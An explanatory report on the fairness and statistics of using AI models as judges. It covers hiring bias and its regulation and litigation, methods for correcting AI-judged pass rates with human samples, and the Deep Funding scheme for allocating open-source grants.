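Bias can also depend on the tool an applicant used. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common to test whether language models favoured their own versions over equivalent human ones. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that study chose their own version 67 to 82% of the time, and that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. As with self-preference on benchmarks, some of this could reflect better writing, but an applicant who wrote an honest CV unaided would be at the same disadvantage either way.

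Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, half of them strong matches and half moderate. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges had only the letter, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below.

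The effect was much smaller when the judges also saw the candidate's CV, as they normally would. The most favoured model's advantage fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had practically none. Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst case, where weaker candidates used a favoured model and stronger candidates used a disfavoured one, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones.

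Measurable features of the letters, including their readability and how closely they matched the job advertisement, explained most of the preferences, leaving little evidence that the judges recognised a particular model's writing. An employer could therefore reduce the problem by scoring the CV and ignoring the letter, or by choosing a judge less sensitive to style. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it doesn't show how applicants who avoid AI would fare against those who use it.

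Even a perfectly neutral judge can't recover the information that application letters lose when AI writes them. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the website Freelancer.com, where a well-written application used to be a sign of a good worker. The study found that widespread AI writing removed most of that information and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result. This is a reason to use work simulations or interviews instead of letters.

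### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to regulate hiring algorithms directly. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, summarises Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring decisions must have it independently audited for bias every year and tell candidates about it in advance. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

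In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the law's enforcement in the two years to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially. The department has promised to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Employers also have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this limits the law's effect, because an outsider who finds no published audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it didn't apply.

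A compliant audit may not reveal much, because the city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers and positions. Pooling concealed the disparities at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report a separate ratio for each position.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in the United States, alleging that its AI hiring tools discriminated against applicants like him. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. Some of the rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but disproportionately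 exclude one group.

In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed further claims to proceed, including one that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger classes of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so repeats past bias, which Workday disputes.

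On 10 November, Workday asked the court to refuse that request and to split the age claim into individual cases. It argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also points out that applicants described the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and without them nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

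The case matters more because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority, which leaves much of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned the use of AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated tool.

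### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment as high-risk, along with AI that decides admission to education or evaluates what students have learned. Unlike Ofqual's rules, which forbid AI as the sole marker, the Act allows these uses under conditions. Gao and colleagues mention two, that the system is assessed against the Act's requirements and that it is continually monitored once in use.

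Under the Act's original timetable, these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues gave in May. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, so the August date in older guides may be unreliable for employers and universities.

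## Using a small human sample to correct a judge's scores

Some organisations use an AI judge to assess a whole collection of work rather than any one person's. An education authority may want to know what share of this year's essays meets a standard, or a conference may want to know how many of its submissions have a serious flaw. An AI judge can read everything, but its mistakes distort the estimate, and running it on more work only repeats them. If people also judge a few hundred of the same pieces, the organisers can measure the mistakes and correct the estimate. This method keeps the same judge, unlike one scheme for funding open-source software, which uses a small human sample to help choose between models.

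### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an AI judge passes 66% of 10,000 essays. The share that deserves to pass depends on how often the judge passes good essays (its sensitivity, q₁) and how often it fails bad ones (its specificity, q₀). If a share t of the essays is good, the judge's pass rate p is made up of good essays that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

p = t × q₁ + (1 − t) × (1 − q₀)

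Solving for t gives

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge passes 90% of good essays and fails 70% of bad ones, t is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 60%. The counts confirm this, since the judge passes 5,400 of the 6,000 good essays and 1,200 of the 4,000 bad ones, which makes 6,600 of the 10,000 essays, or 66%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to AI judges. They point out that the bias can go either way. This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the essays are good, and too low when more are. The pass rate also changes less than the share of good essays does. If that share rose from 50% to 60%, the pass rate would rise only from 60% to 66%.

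### How certain the corrected rate is

In practice, the authority has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample. Suppose teachers mark 200 essays chosen at random, passing 120 and failing 80. The judge passes 108 of the 120 and fails 56 of the 80, which gives the 90% and 70% above. A different 200 essays would have given slightly different figures, so the corrected rate needs a margin of error. Apart from small adjustments, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues use is t ± 1.96 × SE, where

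SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of essays that the AI marked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad essays in the human sample. With 10,000 AI verdicts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ones. The margin is 8.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 51% and 69%. An authority that reported the AI's pass rate as the true rate would publish an incorrect figure of 66%, give or take one point.

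Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the comparisons as the sample. The correction brought the average error in six chatbots' win rates close to zero, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. In another of their examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but the judge in that example passes only 30% of the work, the same share it would pass if all the work were bad. An interval that narrow would take about 650 labels for the 10,000 essays.

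The authority might do better to ignore the AI and use the teachers' pass rate in their own sample, which also estimates the true rate and has a margin of only 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats a human sample of the same size, assuming unlimited AI verdicts and a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work. The judge has to be more than about 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better if the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

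### Prediction-powered inference

The sensitivity and specificity correction uses the teachers' marks only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores what the sample shows directly about the share of good essays. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It starts with the AI's pass rate and subtracts the AI's average error in the sample:

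t = AI rate on all essays − (AI rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

In the example, the corrected pass rate is 66 − (66 − 60), or 60%. The method also works for marks. If an AI gives a university's essays an average mark of 61, and its marks in the sample average 4 points below the lecturers', the corrected average is 65.

A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human sample:

t = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate on all essays − AI rate in the sample)

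Suppose the AI passes 66% of all the essays but 70% of those in the sample. The sampled essays are probably slightly better than the rest, so the teachers' pass rate on the sample is a little too high. The number λ determines how far to lower that rate, and it is close to 0 for a judge whose verdicts barely help predict the teachers'. For the judge in the example, the best value of λ is about 0.63, which would lower the estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

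Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. With 10,000 AI verdicts and the 200 human ones, they produce these results:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts alone | 66% | 0.9 |
| Human sample alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 60% | 8.7 |
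| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 5.9 |
| PPI++ | 60% | 5.4 |

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the older correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. In this example, teachers would have to mark about 320 essays to match that precision without the AI.

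### Why the sample has to be random and current

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the AI's average error is the same in the sample as in the rest of the work. Suppose the authority reuses a sample from last year, when 80% of the essays were good. The judge would have passed 78% of those essays, two points fewer than the teachers. The method would therefore add two points to the judge's pass rate of 66% this year, giving 68%, although the true rate is 60%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 60%, because the judge passes the same shares of good and bad essays as before. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason. In their simulation, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share of good work changed.

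That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between the sample and the other essays. Teachers who pick the sample themselves may choose clear cases, because these are quick to mark. The judge might then fail 90% of the bad essays in the sample but only 70% among the others. The formula would give (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 70%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 66%.

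Correcting two groups with one shared sample can also create a false difference between them. Suppose 60% of the essays are good at each of two schools, but the second school's weak essays are longer and the judge fails only half of them. The judge passes 66% of essays at the first school and 74% at the second. If the authority measured the judge's errors only at the first school, the corrected figures would be 60% for the first school and 73% for the second, widening the false gap from 8 points to 13.

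The gap grows because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this quantity for AI judges of answers to test questions. For the judge Mistral Large on biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A shared correction in biology put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. An employer that wants to compare groups of applicants therefore needs a human-scored sample from each group.

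### How many human reviews an AI judge saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the common practice of using human ratings only to show that the AI agrees with them, then discarding them and relying on the AI alone. Kim proposes two-stage sampling, in which the AI rates every piece of work and people rate a random sample. The final estimate uses a predicted human rating for every piece and corrects the predictions with the real human ratings, giving more weight to pieces that were less likely to be selected. Because the organisers set the selection probabilities themselves, the estimate remains valid even if the AI predicts badly.

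The proposal's main addition is a way to plan the number of reviews in advance. Suppose a study without AI would need n* human ratings, and the AI can rate N pieces. Kim's formula for the variance implies that the number of human ratings needed is

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

where R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings predict. For a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, the results are:

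| Correlation between AI and human ratings | R² | Human ratings needed with 400 AI ratings | With 2,000 AI ratings | With unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and half the work is good, its R² is 0.36 if it is right 80% of the time, 0.64 at 90% and 0.81 at 95%. Bronkhorst and Becker found a correlation of 0.63 between their model and experienced assessors, which corresponds to an R² of 0.40, so such a judge could save at most 40% of the human ratings. Kim argues that an AI does not have to reach a set level of agreement to be useful, because even a weak judge saves some work.

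People can also review more of the work on which the AI is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 pieces are split evenly between two kinds, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with an R² of 0.3. The best plan needs 94 human ratings, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Ignoring the difference would require about 101, so the gain is modest. The gain reached 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim reports.

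All these plans depend on a pilot study to estimate R². If the pilot is too small or uses unusually easy work, the estimate will probably be too high, and the organisers will collect too few human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a cautious estimate. The method also treats the human rating as correct, so it can't make up for unreliable human marking.

### A correct average does not make each score fair

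When the authority corrects its pass rate to 60%, the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 essays don't change. The judge has still failed 600 good essays and passed 1,200 bad ones. The correction shows roughly how many mistakes there are, but not which essays they affect, so it doesn't help a student who was wrongly failed. Teachers could find the 600 by rereading all 3,400 fails, but that would take 17 times as much marking as the sample did and leave the 1,200 undeserved passes in place.

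The mistakes may also fall mainly on one group. If most of the 600 students write in a second language, the corrected pass rate will be right for the whole year but much too low for second-language writers. Marks on a scale have the same problem. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 to all of Claude's marks, which would leave a First that Claude had marked 12 too low still about 8 too low. These corrections are suitable for monitoring a school system or comparing two ways of teaching, but they don't justify letting an uncorrected AI verdict decide anyone's grade or job application.

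### The alternative annotator test

For individual verdicts, an organisation needs to know whether the AI is a reasonable substitute for another human marker. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test, the alt-test, that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they measure how closely that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and then do the same for the AI's label.
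3. They calculate the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both shares.
4. They test whether the AI's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the time and money that the AI saves. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
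5. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the AI is closer to the other markers on 24 of 100 items, an expert is closer on 26, and they tie on 50. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 0.74 and the expert's is 0.76. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI only has to beat 0.56, which it does comfortably. Passing the alt-test therefore means that the AI is not worse than a person by more than the allowance.

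Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, chatbot conversations and photographs of skin lesions. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench and SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries. Three models did pass on a sample from SummEval when their instructions included four rated examples. When the researchers varied the allowance for four of the models, values below 0.05 led to failure on every dataset but one, and values above 0.3 let nearly every model pass on nearly every dataset.

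The alt-test does not correct for chance agreement as kappa does. On SummEval, the scores from the small model Mistral-v3 had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores, yet it did at least as well as a person more often than any other model did. People had given 89% of the summaries full marks for consistency, and Mistral-v3 gave most of them full marks too. Calderon and colleagues suggest a reweighted version of the test for such cases and advise testing each criterion separately. On the skin lesions, for example, the models passed on criteria about colour but did poorly on those about shape.

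Under the alt-test, the best possible judge of categories always gives the majority's label. This makes sense if the minority is mistaken, but not if both answers are reasonable.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Even a single marker may find two verdicts on the same essay equally defensible, for instance because the rubric doesn't define "well organised". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the marker has to choose either "pass" or "fail", the data won't show that the other verdict was also acceptable. If the AI tends to choose that other verdict, measures of agreement count its choices as errors.

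Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking people and AI judges for every answer they consider reasonable. They compared the two approaches on 11 tasks, including judging whether online comments were toxic. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge when each rater gave a single answer, and Mistral Small was the second worst. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small was the best and Claude's decisions were about 30% less consistent with people's. The evidence is partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only single human answers, so the researchers assumed how often people would have accepted the alternative, and repeated the analysis with different assumptions.

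Indeterminacy also limits how precisely a pass rate can be corrected. If 50% of essays clearly deserve to pass, 30% clearly deserve to fail, and either verdict is reasonable for the rest, the true pass rate could be anything from 50% to 70%. Marking more essays won't narrow that range. The authority has to decide whether borderline students get the benefit of the doubt, and tell the markers. Guerdan and colleagues recommend such a rule, or a "maybe" option, wherever possible. Where neither is possible, organisers can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of the data. In their experiments, doing this for 100 items worked nearly as well as doing it for the full set.

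### When the judge declines to answer

A judge with permission to answer "cannot assess" creates a similar problem for anyone who measures its agreement with people. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items, in which the human labels also include "cannot assess":

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item if either side abstained | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
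| Count it as "criterion not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

Organisers who leave abstentions out should also report how often the judge abstained, because a kappa of 0.7 means much less if the judge skipped 40% of the work than if it skipped 5%. Counting an abstention as a failed criterion may match what happens in use, but it penalises the student or applicant for the judge's uncertainty. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third answer preserves the most information, but organisers then have to decide whether a wrong "cannot assess" is as serious as a wrong pass.

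Dropping abstentions can also bias a pass rate. Suppose a judge decides 9,000 of 10,000 essays and abstains on the other 1,000. If 6,000 of the decided essays and 200 of the abstentions are good, the true pass rate is 62%, but even a perfect correction based only on the decided essays would give 67%. Sending the abstentions to teachers avoids this bias and gives those students a proper decision.

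### When the model or the submissions change

A correction can become outdated when a company updates the model, someone edits the instructions, or students start to write differently. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 66% to 72% in a year. With the old error rates, the formula gives an estimated true rate of 70%, up from 60%. But if students have learned what the judge rewards, and the share of bad essays it fails has dropped from 70% to 55%, the true rate is still 60%. The AI's verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

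Rerunning the judge on essays that people have already marked will reveal a change in the model, and Fiedler notes that industry guidance already recommends this whenever the judge changes. To detect a change in the students, teachers have to mark a fresh random sample, because the old essays contain none of the students' new tactics. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a change in the judge's abstention rate is often the first visible sign of trouble, and monitoring it takes no extra work.

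A small sample may miss an important change in the judge's error rates. If teachers mark 200 essays each year and 80 of them are bad, a fall in the judge's specificity from 70% to 55% would only just be statistically significant. An organisation can pool several months of human marks to get a larger sample, but if the judge changed partway through, the pooled error rates will be wrong for both periods. It is safer to record which version of the model produced each verdict and start a new sample whenever the version changes.

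## Dividing money among open-source projects

Deep Funding, the scheme that uses a small human sample to choose between models, divides money among open-source software projects. These projects publish code that anyone can use for free, and most depend on other open-source code. Someone who writes a small library may earn nothing from it, even if hundreds of larger programs need it to run. A donor who wants to pay such people fairly has to decide how much credit each piece of code deserves for the programs that use it.

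Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, launched the scheme with $250,000. According to *DeepFunding*, by Gitcoin, an organisation that runs grant rounds for open-source software, $170,000 was for the projects, $40,000 for the AI model that best matched a human jury, and $40,000 for the best open-source models. The organisers started with 11 programs that run the Ethereum network, then added their dependencies and the dependencies of those. This produced more than 40,000 links between projects and their dependencies. Each link needs a weight, which is the share of the credit for a project that belongs to the dependency. Jurors later typically took 1.3 minutes to compare two dependencies, so even one comparison per link would take nearly 870 hours.

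Simpler methods can produce odd results. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, gives the example of a funding round in which an analytics dashboard received as much as a group representing all the programs that run the network. Owocki's (2026) guide, also titled *Deep Funding*, presents the scheme as a way to avoid lobbying and popularity contests.

### Distilled human judgement

The organisers call their method distilled human judgement. It is like a teacher marking only 100 of 1,000 assignments. Several AI models mark all 1,000, and the marks for the other 900 come from the model that best matches the teacher's 100. In Deep Funding, anyone can submit a model that assigns a weight to every link, and jurors judge a sample of the links. The jurors compare two dependencies of the same project, choose the more important one and estimate how many times more important it is.

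Suppose three projects, A, B and C, are to share $100,000. The jury decides that A is worth four times as much as B, and B twice as much as C. A simple scoring rule, similar to the one in the first contest, adds up the squared errors on a logarithmic scale:

error = Σ (log₂(model's ratio) − log₂(jury's ratio))²

The logarithms make a ratio that is twice too high count the same as one that is twice too low. Three models might score as follows:

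| Model | A | B | C | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3.5 | 2 | 0.04 |

Model 3 wins, so A gets $70,000, B $20,000 and C $10,000. The organisers originally planned to blend the most accurate models, which can reduce error when the models err in opposite directions. Averaging models 1 and 2, for example, gives an error of 1.01, about half that of either model.

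Gooen (2018) described this idea before Deep Funding, in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*. In the example, a trusted reviewer has no time to read all of 100 research papers. Other people predict the reviewer's score for each paper, the reviewer then scores ten papers chosen at random, and the predictors earn money for accuracy. The reviewer can spend 40 hours on each of the ten papers instead of four hours on each of the 100. Gooen expected that machine-learning systems could eventually learn to make the predictions.

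Deep Funding adopted the scaling but relied much less on in-depth judgement. Its first jurors typically spent less than three minutes on a comparison, so the contest rewarded models for predicting fairly quick opinions.

### How closely jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Some comparisons were between the main Ethereum projects, which are all important, and others were between dependencies, which range from essential code to minor scripting tools.

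| | Main projects | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Pairs with exactly two judgements | 60 | 28 |
| Agreement on the better project | 63% | 89% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Agreement of 63% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26, and 89% to about 0.78. With 60 pairs, the margin of error on the 63% figure is 12 points either way. If every pair has a right answer and jurors err independently, 63% agreement means that each juror is right about 75% of the time. Even a perfect model would then disagree with a given juror on about a quarter of these comparisons. Jurors who thought for longer did not make noticeably better decisions.

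Allan Niemerg, who later took over the collection of jury data, counts about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg reports that jurors disagreed about which project was better 40% of the time. Jurors typically rated the project they preferred as five times as valuable as the other, but the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold.

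Disagreement among jurors could explain most of that gap, even if no juror exaggerates. Suppose every juror rates the winner five times as high as the loser, but two jurors pick different winners 40% of the time. The opposing answers partly cancel out, and their average on a logarithmic scale is a ratio of about 2.

The formula for combining jurors' answers also affects who gets paid. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. If two jurors say "twice" and a third says "999 times", minimising squared errors on the logarithmic scale gives a ratio of about 16, while minimising absolute errors gives 2. The organisers have used both squared errors and Huber loss, a compromise that limits the influence of extreme answers. David Gasquez, a participant, reports in *Deep Funding*, his list of open problems, that Huber loss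 in the pilot gave the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum about 30% of the weight, a share that jurors did not find reasonable.

### From a contest to prediction markets

In the trial, which ended in late 2025, the organisers used the best of 30 entries to divide money among 45 projects, far fewer than originally planned. They also tested a prediction market, in which people bet on the jury's verdicts. Both methods were then used in a larger round worth $350,000.

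In the market for the main projects, each project has a token that pays out according to the weight the jury gives that project. If the jury gives a project 3% of the credit, its token pays 3 cents. Traders who expect that verdict buy the token below 3 cents and sell it above that. The organisers divide the money using the resulting prices as weights, and the jury's verdict determines which traders profit.

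Yeung and colleagues wanted to replace the contest with a market, partly because entrants could submit several models and win if any of them happened to do well. In a market, people bet money on their predictions and can stick to the projects they know. They also argue that prices should be less noisy than jurors' answers, because traders can't predict which juror will make a careless mistake.

The organisers' *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives an example of a payment that depends on three markets. If the first market sets the weight of the program go-ethereum at 10%, the program is allocated $35,000. The second market estimates its originality, the share of its value that comes from its own work. If that estimate is 80%, go-ethereum keeps $28,000, and the third market divides the other $7,000 among its dependencies.

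The model that won the trial also helped decide which projects could take part. It chose 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers then removed 27 that were inactive or did not count as infrastructure. They added the remaining 53 to 44 projects from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository, making 98. The model's success on the trial's projects was little evidence that it could choose well among the new candidates.

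The organisers say that attempts to manipulate the market would make it more resilient, because other traders could profit by correcting the price. If a project pushed its originality to 100% and the jury later set it at 80%, traders who had bet against it at less than 20 cents would make money. But manipulation can still pay if too few people trade. A project might spend $1,000 on tokens, at an average of 1.5 cents each, to raise its weight from 1% to 2%. If the jury then set the weight at 1%, the project would lose $333 on the tokens but gain $3,500 in funding. When the organisers published their update, traders had placed only $1,500 in bets.

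Gitcoin's rules for the round also let an evaluator's judgement override the price when manipulation is suspected or prices are very volatile. Yeung and colleagues propose letting anyone pay for a jury to check a weight, and expect the threat of a check to discourage cheating. Such checks would be closer to an option Gooen considered in 2018, in which the reviewer picks the most doubtful predictions. Gooen warned that predictors might then concentrate on the items they expected the reviewer to choose.

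### AI suggestions in the jury's app

Niemerg built a new app, Verdict, to make the jury's work easier. For each pair of main projects, it shows AI-written summaries and suggests which project is more valuable and by how much. Niemerg first tried to imitate the ten most active jurors with a language model, but the imitations tended to choose the first option and to give "five times" as the difference in value. The final version bases its suggestions on a list of weights by Gasquez. Niemerg told the language model to depart from that list less than 10% of the time and also used the list to set the tone of the summaries, so the summaries and suggestions are not independent of each other.

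For dependencies, the app fills in all the weights and asks a project's maintainers to correct them. With a list of 70 dependencies, they might change four to seven. This is much easier than starting from nothing, but maintainers may leave a weight alone because they agree with it, are unsure or lack time.

Niemerg replies that jurors previously had no idea what a reasonable ratio looked like, and that they are free to reject the suggestions. Jurors praised the summaries more than anything else in the app. Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified their most important dependencies, and one gave a dependency more weight because of planned work that the AI did not know about. These reactions suggest that the AI's weights were often sensible, but they can't show how much the weights influenced the jurors' answers. The organisers could find out by hiding the suggestions from a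 random half of the jurors.

Some contestants expected the effect to be large. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas treated the pre-filled weights as the best guide to the jury's answers, assuming that most jurors would change only a few. Blending these weights with other public data reduced the error by only 12%, even though Anas had tuned the blend on the same answers. The AI's weights also set the starting prices in the market for dependencies. If neither traders nor maintainers change them, the AI's first guess will decide the payments and appear to have passed a human check.

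### Doing well on a few known answers

The contest on dependencies required 3,677 weights across 83 projects, but its public leaderboard used only 162 of them, from three projects. About a week before the deadline, the organisers published the jury's weights for those three. Anas copied them into the entry, which reduces its error on the public leaderboard to almost zero without improving the predictions for the other 80 projects.

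Ash, another entrant in the same thread, had made more than 50 submissions without getting the error much below 0.27. A new model, based partly on how often each project's code used each dependency, had a higher error, 0.36, but did almost as well on a project left out of its tuning as on those used to tune it. Ash studied its mistakes on the three published projects and wrote instructions that helped a language model avoid them, which cut the error on those projects to 0.075. Ash acknowledged that only the unpublished answers would show whether the method worked on other projects.

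A third entrant measured the problem directly. The entrant's model had an average error of 0.0029 on links from projects it had partly seen. When the entrant left out a whole project, the average error was 0.0151, about five times as large.

The organisers keep some answers back for the final ranking, to reward models that work on new projects. This helps, but a model can still win by luck if the hidden sample is small. The first contest's public data contained 628 comparisons, and entrants had seen 407 of them during the contest. Suppose 30 equally good models each have a 65% chance of matching any one of the other 221. If their errors are independent, the luckiest model will match about 72%, and the organisers will pay projects according to weights that are no better than anyone else's.

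### Predicting the jury or the value of a project

A contestant earns more by predicting the jury's opinion than by correcting it. If jurors undervalue an obscure library, a model that also undervalues it will beat one that values it correctly. One entrant in the first contest, duemelin, deliberately relied on the contest's data and scoring formula instead of outside facts about the projects (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*). This was a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but the model learned what jurors preferred without any check on whether they were right.

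The jury's preferences may not match how much other software needs a project. Anas's entry for the main projects tested PageRank, which gives a project a high score when many other important projects depend on it. Its rank correlation with the jury's weights was −0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 98 projects. Jurors gave high weights to programs that run the network and to technical specifications, though no other project in the data depends on them. The jurors may have been right, and the scheme can still pass money to dependencies through the originality scores. Anas dropped PageRank because it did not help predict the jury's weights, which was the right decision for the contest either way.

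Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that jurors may be biased. They suggest hiding the jurors' identities so that traders can't bet on individual preferences. Traders could still use published comparisons to learn the preferences that most jurors share.

A related experiment shows that models can sometimes predict funding decisions. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models forecast how a grant programme would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. But a model could do this well by predicting which projects were popular, whether or not they deserved the money.

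Gasquez points out that Deep Funding has no procedure for testing whether its final weights are good, and asks why the organisers don't set payments directly from the jury's comparisons. With enough comparisons, they could do this using the Bradley-Terry model or a similar method. For thousands of dependencies, however, they would still need a model to estimate weights for those the jury hasn't compared.

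### Links that no juror judges

The organisers respond to those gaps by saying that contestants and traders don't know which links the jury will check. Yeung and colleagues compare them to students who have to study every topic because any of them might come up in the exam. The argument works if the jury chooses links at random and checks enough of them. In the example with three projects, if the jury had compared only A and B, a model with weights of 40%, 10% and 50% would have scored perfectly. C would have received half the money without any human evidence that it deserved it.

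Verdict asked jurors to pick the three most valuable projects and then offered seven random ones, which they could swap for others, so the projects they judged were not a random sample. This collected more evidence on the projects that would receive most of the money, but less on the rest. Almost all the judgements on dependencies came from maintainers whom the programme's leader, Devansh Mehta, had met or called. A model that agrees with these maintainers may do worse on projects whose maintainers never took part. The statistical corrections for a pass rate have the same problem, because they also need a representative sample.

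The jury also sees only links that an AI has already kept. Niemerg's system cut the list from 13,099 links to 5,314 by removing those that seemed unused or indirect. This spared maintainers from judging long lists of irrelevant tools, but a dependency that the AI wrongly removed could not be paid unless somebody noticed. By the time of their update, the organisers had 240 judgements on dependencies.

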